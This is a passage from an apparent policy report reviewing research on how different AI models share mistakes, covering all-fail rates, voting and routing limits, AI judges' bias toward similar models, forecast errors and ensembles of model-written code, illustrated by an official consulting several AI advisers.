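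The formula assumes that the advisers' errors are similar in size, that the correlation is the same for every pair, and that the official weights the estimates equally. It also leaves out any bias that all the advisers share. If every model learned from reports that understate troop numbers by a fifth, the average will also be a fifth too low. Chen's correlation of 0.46 is based on whether models answer test questions correctly, not on how far off their numerical estimates are, so the figure of 1.7 is only an illustration.

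The formula does not describe majority votes either. Averaging can cancel errors when one estimate is too high and another too low, but a majority vote is right only if most advisers are right on that question. Chen gives a separate limit for votes, using a model in which one hidden factor pushes all the advisers towards right or wrong answers together. If each adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.46, even an unlimited panel gets about 2.9 percent of questions wrong. This hidden correlation differs from the correlation between the advisers' right and wrong marks. Chen admits that an earlier version of the analysis confused the two and exaggerated one result more than tenfold. A regulator writing a correlation into a rule would have to specify which kind it meant.

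### The all-fail rate and its ceiling

The all-fail rate, which Chen writes as β, is the share of questions that every model in a set gets wrong. A system that chooses one of the models' answers will also get those questions wrong, however it chooses, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

That ceiling applies to a majority vote, a router (which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly) and a cascade (which sends each question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low). It also limits what a buyer can gain. If the best single model is wrong on 10 percent of questions and all the models are wrong together on 6 percent, a perfect method of choosing among their answers would improve on the best model by 4 percentage points, and a real method by less. The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that can produce an answer none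 of its models gave, such as one that averages their answers, or to an official who goes back to the satellite photographs.

Chen credits the ceiling to older work on combining classifiers and adds a practical use for it. Before paying for a router or a voting system, a buyer can give all the models the same questions with known answers, count how often they all fail on the same question, and calculate the most that any such system could gain. The test needs many questions because these shared failures are rare. If a ministry saw none in 100 questions, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

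Many people judge diversity by comparing models two at a time, which is enough for a set of two. For three or more, Chen proves that pairwise correlation does not determine the all-fail rate. The proof needs only three advisers, each wrong on half of all yes-or-no questions, whose errors are independent in every pair, so that any two are wrong together on exactly a quarter of the questions. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. But the errors could also fall in either of these patterns, where each row is a quarter of the questions:

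| Questions | Who is wrong when β = 0 | Who is wrong when β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Nobody | A, B and C |
| Second quarter | A and B | A |
| Third quarter | A and C | B |
| Fourth quarter | B and C | C |

In both columns, each adviser is wrong on two quarters and each pair is wrong together on one. Checking every adviser and every pair would give identical results for sets with all-fail rates of 0, 1/8 and 1/4. A limit on pairwise correlation, such as the 0.5 that *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* proposes for banks, would therefore approve all three sets.

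Whether a buyer should want a low all-fail rate also depends on how it will use the answers. When β is 0, at least one adviser is always right, but the majority is wrong on three-quarters of the questions. When β is 1/4, the majority is wrong on only one quarter. An official who can check answers well should prefer the advisers who never all fail, while one who simply counts votes should prefer the others. Unless a mandate specifies how the institution will use the answers, it can't specify which kind of diversity the institution needs.

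Pairwise correlation can become a worse guide to joint failure as a buyer adds models. Chen considers a common-mode failure, in which every model gets the same fixed share of questions wrong. The official's doctored report is a failure of this kind. Suppose that share is 5 percent, the models' other errors are independent, and each model is wrong 10 percent of the time overall. The correlation between any two models is then about 0.47. Three models all fail on slightly more than 5 percent of questions, and thirty models still all fail on 5 percent. If the same pairwise correlation came from a smoothly varying hidden factor instead, the all-fail rate would keep falling towards zero as the buyer added models.

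### Disagreement as a warning

An official can see that her advisers disagree without knowing which of them is right. On a yes-or-no question, three advisers who agree are either all right or all wrong. So when one adviser is wrong, the chance that at least one other contradicts it is 1 minus the ratio of the rate at which all three fail to that adviser's error rate. For independent advisers who are each wrong 10 percent of the time, that chance is 99 percent. For the advisers who miss 40 percent of the hardest fifth of questions, it is still 87 percent, much better than the result of their vote, which only reduces errors from 10 percent to 7.2 percent. For those who miss 82 percent of the hardest tenth, the chance of a contradiction falls to 45 percent.

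This makes parallel use more helpful for detecting possible errors than for choosing answers, provided that someone has time to respond. The advisers who miss 40 percent of the hardest fifth would disagree on about 20 percent of all questions, and a human would have to investigate each disagreement. Eckhardt and Lee accepted that a detected failure is less serious than an undetected one because control can pass to a "higher authority". They still counted both as failures because they were considering software for critical functions such as flight control, where nobody may be able to take over in time. A ministry with a day to decide would have more time to respond than a pilot.

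Comparing models' answers can catch more errors when the questions are open-ended. Three models that all misidentify a military unit may name three different units, so the official can see that at least two of them are wrong. When the models share the cause of their mistake, they are more likely to name the same wrong unit, which leaves no disagreement for the official to notice.

### Training models to fail differently

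So far this section has treated the advisers' errors as fixed, but a developer could try to train models whose errors overlap less. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold study how far a single dataset can be used to train several models that are each accurate but seldom all wrong about the same case. They prove that this is possible in some settings and impossible in others, depending on why a model fails.

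A model may fail on a case because its training data don't cover it. For example, a training set of past troop movements may include no instance of one rare kind of attack. For every model trained on that set, the rare attack is one of many unlabelled possibilities. Classifying them all as attacks would raise too many false alarms for a model to be accurate, so most likely none of the models will detect the rare attack. The paper proves that in the worst case only more data can fix this. The dataset may have to grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to push the chance of joint failure on such a case below γ, however many models the developer trains. The proof is about simple yes-or-no classification, but the reason behind it is general, because no training method can recover information that the data never contained.

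A model may also fail because of chance in its training, such as the random numbers that set its starting point, and retraining can then help. It helps if the learner is replicable, meaning that the model's prediction on a given case rarely changes when the developer keeps the random numbers fixed and draws a fresh sample of data. Let s be the chance of a change, and let q be the learner's error rate on that case, which must be below one half. The paper proves that k models trained on the same data with fresh random numbers are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √s)^k, for all but a fraction √s of the datasets that the developer might have drawn. If q is 5 percent and s is 1 percent, three models all fail at most 0.8 percent of the time on at least 90 percent of datasets. Replicability helps because it ensures that the failures come mostly from the random numbers, which the developer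 can change.

Replicability takes a great deal of data, so unless it is needed for some other reason, the paper recommends the simpler method of splitting the data and training each model on its own part. If every part is large enough, the models' errors on any given case are independent, so k models that each fail with probability q will all fail with probability q^k. In one setting, where some rule in the class being learned fits the data perfectly, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint failure than two copies of one model trained on all the data. In exchange for independent errors, a buyer may have to accept models that are each less accurate than the single model.

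Splitting works less well if the models share an earlier stage of training. An appendix covers models built on one pretrained base and then trained further with independent data. If bases vary in quality, sharing one makes joint failure more likely, for the same mathematical reason as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose that, on a certain case, models built on half of all possible bases never err, and models built on the other half err 20 percent of the time. Three models on separate bases would all fail together one time in a thousand, and three on a shared base would do so four times in a thousand. Repeating only the later training generally can't remove a blind spot in the base.

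The paper leaves generative tasks, which include most of what a chatbot does, to future work, and rival developers are unlikely to divide the internet between them. But a government could divide data it controls. A defence ministry with a private archive of past crises, for example, could split it between two suppliers for fine-tuning. The two models would still share any blind spots from their public training data, and each would have seen fewer past crises, but they would not both learn from the same misfiled report.

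## Whether models from different companies make the same mistakes

When two models from different companies both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing at random. Researchers disagree about why. Some of the overlap may come from how developers build their models, and some from the questions, which can be hard for everyone or include a wrong answer that looks right to almost anyone. Shared errors from either source would mislead the official with troops near her border, but she can reduce only those from the first by choosing her suppliers well.

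### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

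On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models picking wrong options at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, random picks would match 13 percent of the time, but the average pair matched 42 percent of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face matched more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM.

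Having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that listed architectures. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average made matching errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On these figures, a buyer who replaced a second model from the same company with an equally accurate one from a rival would reduce the rate of matching errors by only a few points.

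Some pairs of models from different companies made very similar mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An agency that bought both models would have gained almost no diversity by using two vendors.

The researchers also had twenty models from five companies rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task that involves more judgement. They rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between the models' ratings and the human ones correlated at about 0.65. Sharing a developer made no clear difference to the correlation. The human ratings are also a matter of opinion, so some of the model ratings that differed from them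 may have been reasonable rather than mistaken.

Accurate models agree with each other a lot because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this. It compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

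On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree 82 percent of the time, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If two models with that accuracy agree 91 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less. When a question has more than two options, the measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a model that is 51 percent sure of an answer and one that is 49 percent sure count as nearly alike.

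Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend. The models they tested are well behind today's best. If the trend has continued, the frontier developers' models will be among the most alike in their mistakes, but that is an extrapolation.

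Similar mistakes also make models poor judges of each other. An official with two conflicting answers might ask a third model which one is right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

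Kim and colleagues found that a model used to judge other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. It also underrates models more accurate than itself. They recommend checking every judge against questions with known answers. Without this check, an agency that let one vendor's model settle disagreements between two others would tend to favour whichever model was more like the judge.

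### Forecasts and estimates

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast events. It measured each error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

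The models made these forecasts in 2025, about questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, so their training text may have included some of the outcomes. In the paper, excluding the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95 percent confidence raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This check is crude because it misses outcomes that only one model had learned and probably excludes some questions that were just easy. Still, the correlation hardly changed, so outcomes known to all three models are unlikely to explain it.

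A more serious difficulty is that every model's error is measured against the same outcome. If two people each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 40 and 60 percent, on questions where the event happens half the time, their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors correlate at 0.96 because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore show that averaging these three models' forecasts would gain little, but they don't show that the models share a flaw. The paper contrasts them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other forecasts.

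The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If they did the same for border crises, all three of the official's advisers would overestimate the danger.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also tested whether the models' bias had reached human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and what eventually happened. After adjustment for the actual outcomes, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced and were much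 more accurate than any of the three models, so staff in a busy ministry might copy a model's answer more readily than they would.

Before ChatGPT, the community and the models tended to be overconfident about the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 between their biases across five topics. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Five topics are too few to establish either number, and the change could easily be chance. But the earlier match suggests that the models learned some of their bias from people. If so, an official who asks a model to check her hunch may be consulting a model that shares her bias.

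*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and avoided the problem of the shared outcome by comparing their forecasts directly. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 differed more from Gemini, though it was about as accurate as the others. A government using Gemini would therefore have gained less variety by adding Kimi than by adding Grok, which is American like Gemini. The researchers think Grok's different training is a plausible reason, but they couldn't check. They used a single tournament and gave no confidence intervals, and later versions of Grok may not be as distinctive.

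The official might also want an estimate, such as how many vehicles a rival could move in a week. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. After the researchers removed this trend, two models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. These were small models, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

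### Open-ended answers

Most advice comes as prose, which is harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them, using 50 answers from each model to each prompt. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

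None of this is error, because there is no correct metaphor for time. It is also unclear how similar the answers should be. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to randomly paired prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they offer this as a reference for the scale, not a proper baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one prompt will share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. When they paired answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72.

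Some of the effect remained, as pairs of Jiang and colleagues' answers to the same prompt were two to three times as likely to have a similarity above 0.8 as the pairs with different ideas. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, and they might not be, since the river is a very old human metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

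They also found that rewording a prompt, for example by telling the model to avoid the obvious answer, made the answers score as more varied on measures of this kind but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. If advice works the same way, an official who rewords her question may get the same assessment in different words.

### Predicting shared failure by compressing text

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell from ordinary prose which models will fail together. They used a file compressor, which shrinks a file by finding patterns in it. Two texts with many patterns in common take up little more space compressed together than one of them does alone. The distance between two texts is the compressed size of the pair minus the smaller of their separate compressed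 sizes, divided by the larger. For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 bytes together, the distance is (600 − 400) / 500, or 0.4. If they take 900 bytes together, they share no patterns that the compressor can use, and the distance is 1.

They applied this to about 190,000 answers that 38 models gave to the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts. Two texts can also seem close because they use the same characters equally often. To remove that effect, they shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted what they could predict from the shuffled versions. The remaining distance depends on the order of the text, including each model's habitual phrases and structures.

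The researchers also gave the models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this count for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. On the resulting scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and about half as much, 0.086, for the pairs whose writing was most different. Differences in meaning barely predicted shared failure, which averaged 0.141 for the pairs most alike in meaning and 0.139 for the most different.

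The method needs only text, so a buyer can use it on closed models and without an answer key. But it predicts shared failure only modestly. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity in meaning, greater distance went with less shared failure on all ten benchmarks, but on six of them the uncertainty range included no effect. The result also depends on the shuffling step, because without it greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Nobody has yet shown that a panel of models chosen with this measure makes fewer mistakes. An agency could reasonably use the measure to decide which pairs of models to test first on its own questions.

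### How much agreement is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the main objection to this research in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that models can agree "too much" only relative to an expected level of agreement, which the analyst has to choose. The answer also depends on which models and questions the analyst includes. Garg also worked on the study of 349 models, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

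The uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 of which every model gets right. On the other 50, each model is right 40 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each model then scores 70 percent overall. Two independent models with that score should agree on 58 percent of questions, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. These two agree on all of the easy questions and 52 percent of the hard ones, which is 76 percent overall. Their chance-adjusted similarity is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.43, even though their mistakes on the hard questions are independent. On the hard questions alone, the similarity is zero.

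Tempting wrong answers can also make errors match more often. Suppose three-quarters of the models that miss a question pick the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unconnected models that both miss the question will then match 59 percent of the time, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. They gave every answer option its own difficulty, so the method also accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

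Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reached a similar result with 24 models. Beyond overall skill, the largest shared pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. The remaining structure was marginal, and Ali traced it to that small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests the opposite. The best models' scores on 62 tasks correlated at 0.90, and at 0.84 after controlling for the average score on each question. But if weaker models contributed to that average, part of the 0.84 may only reflect that strong models are strong at the same things.

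| Study | What it compared | Result | Correction for the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 and 71 models on multiple-choice tests | Same wrong answer in 42% and 60% of shared errors | None |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 models on two benchmarks | Mistakes more alike as accuracy rises | For accuracy, not difficulty |
| Jiang and colleagues | 25 models on open-ended prompts | Similarity of 0.71–0.82 | None |
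| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models on 568 forecasts | Error correlations of 0.74–0.82 | None |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 models on 529 estimates | Error correlations of 0.60–0.69 | For the size of the true answer |
| Tieman and Markou | 38 models on ten benchmarks | Shared failure of 0.167 for similar pairs, 0.086 for different ones | For tempting wrong answers, not difficulty |
| Jo and colleagues | The two leaderboards again | Most excess agreement disappears | For both |

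The objection about question difficulty applies less to Tieman and Markou's comparison than to the other figures that don't correct for difficulty. Tieman and Markou predict how often two models will both be wrong from each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could raise every pair's score. But all the pairs faced the same questions, so difficulty is a poor explanation for why some pairs shared half as many failures as others.

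Correcting for difficulty can also hide shared mistakes. Under this method, a question counts as hard if many models get it wrong. If every developer's models share a blind spot, the affected questions will count as hard and the models will look independent. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which probably share a good deal of architecture and training. When they analysed those models alone, the mistakes seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models.

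They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so they leave open whether the mostly commercial models on HELM are too much alike. They do find some real similarity on Hugging Face, where the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to model family and contributor than to any difference in subject knowledge.

The official can partly sidestep this dispute. If all three of her advisers miss an attack, she is equally misled whether the signs were faint or the models were trained on the same text. To judge her risk, she needs the uncorrected rate at which the models fail together. The corrected rate helps her decide what to do about that risk. A differently built model might help if the current ones share a blind spot, but if the questions are hard for any model, a fourth supplier won't help and she should spend the money on better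 evidence.

An agency could give human analysts the same questions to help determine whether a shared error comes from the models or from the question itself. If most analysts get a question right and every model gets it wrong, the problem is probably in the models. The result would also depend on which analysts the agency chose.

### Why the mistakes overlap

Training text is the most popular explanation for shared mistakes. All the large developers train on much of the public internet, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that such collections contain many factual errors, some of which models repeat. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about the history of writing from models made by four competing organisations. The models' false positives followed much the same pattern (average rank correlation 0.91), as did their false negatives (0.94). The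 paper attributes this to training text. The match between human and model bias on Metaculus fits the same explanation.

This evidence is circumstantial because it comes from comparing finished products that resemble each other in many ways. A proper test would be to train several models that differ only in their training text. That would be expensive with large models, but researchers could do it with small ones.

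Similar post-training could add to the overlap. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If every company rewards much the same answers, the models may acquire the same habits, including the same misplaced confidence. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. This is the most direct support so far, though they call their analysis of causes preliminary. Post-training can also reduce the overlap because, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it reduces some errors copied from the training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

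Some models resemble each other because one was partly derived from the other. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's output, and the new model may pick up the old one's mistakes. Developers may also train on AI-written text unintentionally when they collect text from the internet, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as a possible source of the repetition they found. Shared lineage is the most likely explanation for very similar pairs such as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, and for the groups on Hugging Face. There is much less evidence that it explains the overlap between models from the leading American companies, which keep the details of their training private. Overlap can also be strong without shared lineage, since Fortuna and Bertalanič found no detectable difference in overlap between models of the same family and models of different families.

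Shared architecture looks like a weaker explanation for shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models with the same architecture, but those models may often share a lineage too. Goel and colleagues studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that nearly all large models use, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

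Models may agree more as they improve because they are converging on the truth, since there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones. This would explain why they choose the same wrong answer only if the answer key is at fault. If the key is wrong on 2 percent of a test's questions, two models that know the right answers will seem to fail together on all of those questions. These false failures make up a twentieth of the errors when models miss 40 percent of the test, but a quarter when they miss 8 percent. Better models would then seem to make more similar mistakes even if they didn't, which could account for part of the trend that Kim and Goel measured.

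In the one study here that checked, faulty answer keys were not the main cause of the errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of the answers in their key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5 percent.

These explanations can all be partly true. A developer trying to sell a model as a second opinion that makes different mistakes, or a government trying to buy one, would have to guess which explanation to act on. The obvious choice is a model trained on different text, but nobody has shown how much that would reduce the overlap in mistakes.

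### When there is no answer key

All the measures of shared error require someone to know the right answer. That is easy for a question like "Which of these four treaties came first?" but may never be possible for "Should the government mobilise?" If the government mobilises and no attack comes, the mobilisation may have deterred an attack, or none may have been coming. If three models all recommended mobilising, nobody will be able to tell whether they made the same mistake.

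Without an answer key, an agency can still measure how often its models agree. It can't calculate Goel and colleagues' similarity score, because that requires knowing how much agreement to expect given the models' accuracy. Tieman and Markou's compression measure needs no key, but they tested its predictions only on benchmarks that had one. For free-form text, Jo and colleagues say it is unclear what a suitable baseline would be.

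The agency could instead break a piece of advice into parts. A recommendation to mobilise depends on claims about which units have moved, how long they can stay in the field, and whether the rival has called up reserves. Analysts can check many of these within weeks. The recommendation also includes forecasts. An office can record these with probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so no model can have learned the outcome in training. After a year or two, the office would have a record of which models make the same mistakes on the kinds of questions it asks, which would be more useful to it than any public benchmark.

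Such a record would leave out the parts of the advice that depend on values, such as how much risk of war is worth running to avoid looking weak. Models may agree on those as well, but calling that agreement a shared error requires a view about the right answer. The record would also contain few of the cases that matter most. Aitchison and colleagues had 113 questions from a single tournament, all resolved within about three months, while a foreign ministry might see a real invasion scare once in several years.

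## What experiments find when models are combined

Several AI models together usually do better than one of them picked at random, but they seldom do better than the best one. When the best model is wrong, another model often has the right answer, but so far neither voting nor automatic selectors have been good at identifying which one.

### Questions that defeat every model

Chen gave the same competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 percent. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, the expected rate was only 2.1 to 2.3 percent. With only 17 such questions, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

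A ministry with three of these models would have an all-fail rate of at least 5.2 percent on the same questions, because any question that all 67 models fail is also failed by any three of them. But an all-fail rate predicted from pairwise correlations would be less inaccurate for three models than for 67. The gap between the predicted and actual rates grew with the number of models, from none for two models to a factor of about two and a half for all 67.

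The share of questions that every model gets wrong also depends on the question format. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that Chen could compare, probably because at least one model in a large group will guess right. Chen then removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models. All 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7 percent, though the smaller group may account for some of that increase. A panel of AI judges graded the free answers, and the rate would be 3.8 percent if one judge's approval were enough and 24.1 percent if the judges had to be unanimous. Still, the free-answer test is closer to an official's work, because her questions rarely come with answer options.

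To keep faulty answer keys from inflating the count, Chen ran a separate test on hard programming problems and kept only those whose reference solution passed the grader. Eighteen models still all failed the same 5 of 63 problems. An agency that runs its own test should have someone check the questions every model fails by hand, which will be quick because there are so few.

Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company. On a mix of benchmarks given to 15 models, the error correlation averaged 0.53 within companies and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If an official averages the advisers' estimates, the correlations from the benchmark mix make four advisers from one company equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and four from different companies equivalent to about 1.7.

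### Picking the right answer

On the same mix of benchmarks, the best model was right 92.3 percent of the time, and at least one of the 15 models was right 96.7 percent of the time. A router that always picked the right model for each question would therefore gain 4.4 percentage points over the best model. Chen built four routers, and they achieved almost none of that gain. The most successful learned from the wording of past questions and got 9 percent of it, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Two others, which were more elaborate, did worse than the best model alone. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, was given a description of each model's strengths but sent every question to the best overall model, so it gained nothing.

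Chen's explanation is that a question's wording contains little information about which model will be right when good models disagree. Likewise, the official with troops near her border can't tell from the question "Is an attack coming?" which of three advisers to believe.

Voting did even worse. Chen formed all 455 trios from the 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. The vote scored an average of 2 points lower on the mix and 10 points lower on the harder test, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. But when Chen used only models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than combining three answers from the best one. The advantage on the mathematics problems was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance. Variety is therefore more likely to help when the suppliers are about equally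 good, as the leading developers may be.

A buyer can use Chen's cheap test, which counts the questions in a graded set that every model gets wrong, to find the most that a router or a voting system could gain over the best single model. To allow for chance, the buyer takes the low end of the 95 percent interval for this all-fail rate, then subtracts that figure and the best model's accuracy from 100 percent. On the mathematics problems, where the best model scored 83.6 percent, the limit is 100 − 3.0 − 83.6, or 13.4 points. On the mix, it is 5.8 points. If a gain of 5.8 points wouldn't justify the cost of the extra system, the buyer doesn't need to evaluate it further.

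The test can rule a system out, but it can't show that one will work, as the results for the four routers show. The estimate is also very imprecise when the set of questions is small. The all-fail rate on the 63 programming problems could be anywhere from 2.6 to 17.6 percent, and the best model scored 82.5 percent, so the possible gain is between zero and 15 percentage points. Running the models is cheap, and all the experiments Chen reports cost about $270. A ministry would spend far more on writing several hundred questions with known answers that resemble its own work.

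### Programs written by several models

Combinations of models are convenient to study in software because tests can show whether a program is correct. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompting strategies. They discarded programs that failed basic checks and combined the outputs of the rest by majority vote. The average program passed every test 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for majority voting among three programs and 91 percent among five.

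The researchers divided each gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced. For example, if independence would have raised a score from 88 to 95 percent and the actual vote reached 91, the ratio would be three-sevenths, or 0.43. The measured ratio was also 0.43 for three programs, and it was 0.44 for five. When all the programs came from one model, the ratios fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

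No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 98 percent alone and 97 percent in the strongest pairing. Results depended heavily on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69 percent of the possible gain in votes of five, while one pair of small models scored lower by voting than its average member did alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weak ones, the opposite of what Goel and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests. Many weak models shared simple faults that the strongest avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. The twelve models did not include the largest frontier models, so the study doesn't show which trend holds for them. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different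 patterns, yet most contained the same underlying mistake. Two AI advisers that get different questions wrong may likewise share one false belief.

Almeida and colleagues reported much larger gains. They used three short exercises and counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed. On one exercise, among pools with very low failure rates, random pairs failed about 11,500 times less often than single programs. Pairs of human-written programs failed about 1,900 times less often.

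Much of the contrast comes from how each study defined success. In Almeida's study, a pair succeeds if either program is right. That measure suits a safety system that either program can shut down, but an official who gets two conflicting answers still has to work out which one is right.

The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Almeida and colleagues compared pairs with the average program in pools where most programs were perfect. Suppose one program in a thousand is faulty, and all the faulty ones fail on exactly the same tests. A random pair will then fail a thousand times less often than a random program, because both members have to be faulty, even though the faults overlap completely. Almeida and colleagues similarly caution that the human programs provided nearly all the reliability in one of their own results, an improvement of more than 2.9 million times from pairing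 human programs with those of small local models.

The tasks also differed. Almeida's exercises have long been available online, so solutions may have been in the models' training data, while Nogueira's team removed problems that were easy for most models.

One of Almeida's results could matter for government advice. On an exercise about factorials, pairing a human program with a model's program reduced failures by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two model programs. People and models found different tests hard. However, the people wrote their programs before language models were common, so an analyst who drafts everything with AI may differ less from the models than they did.

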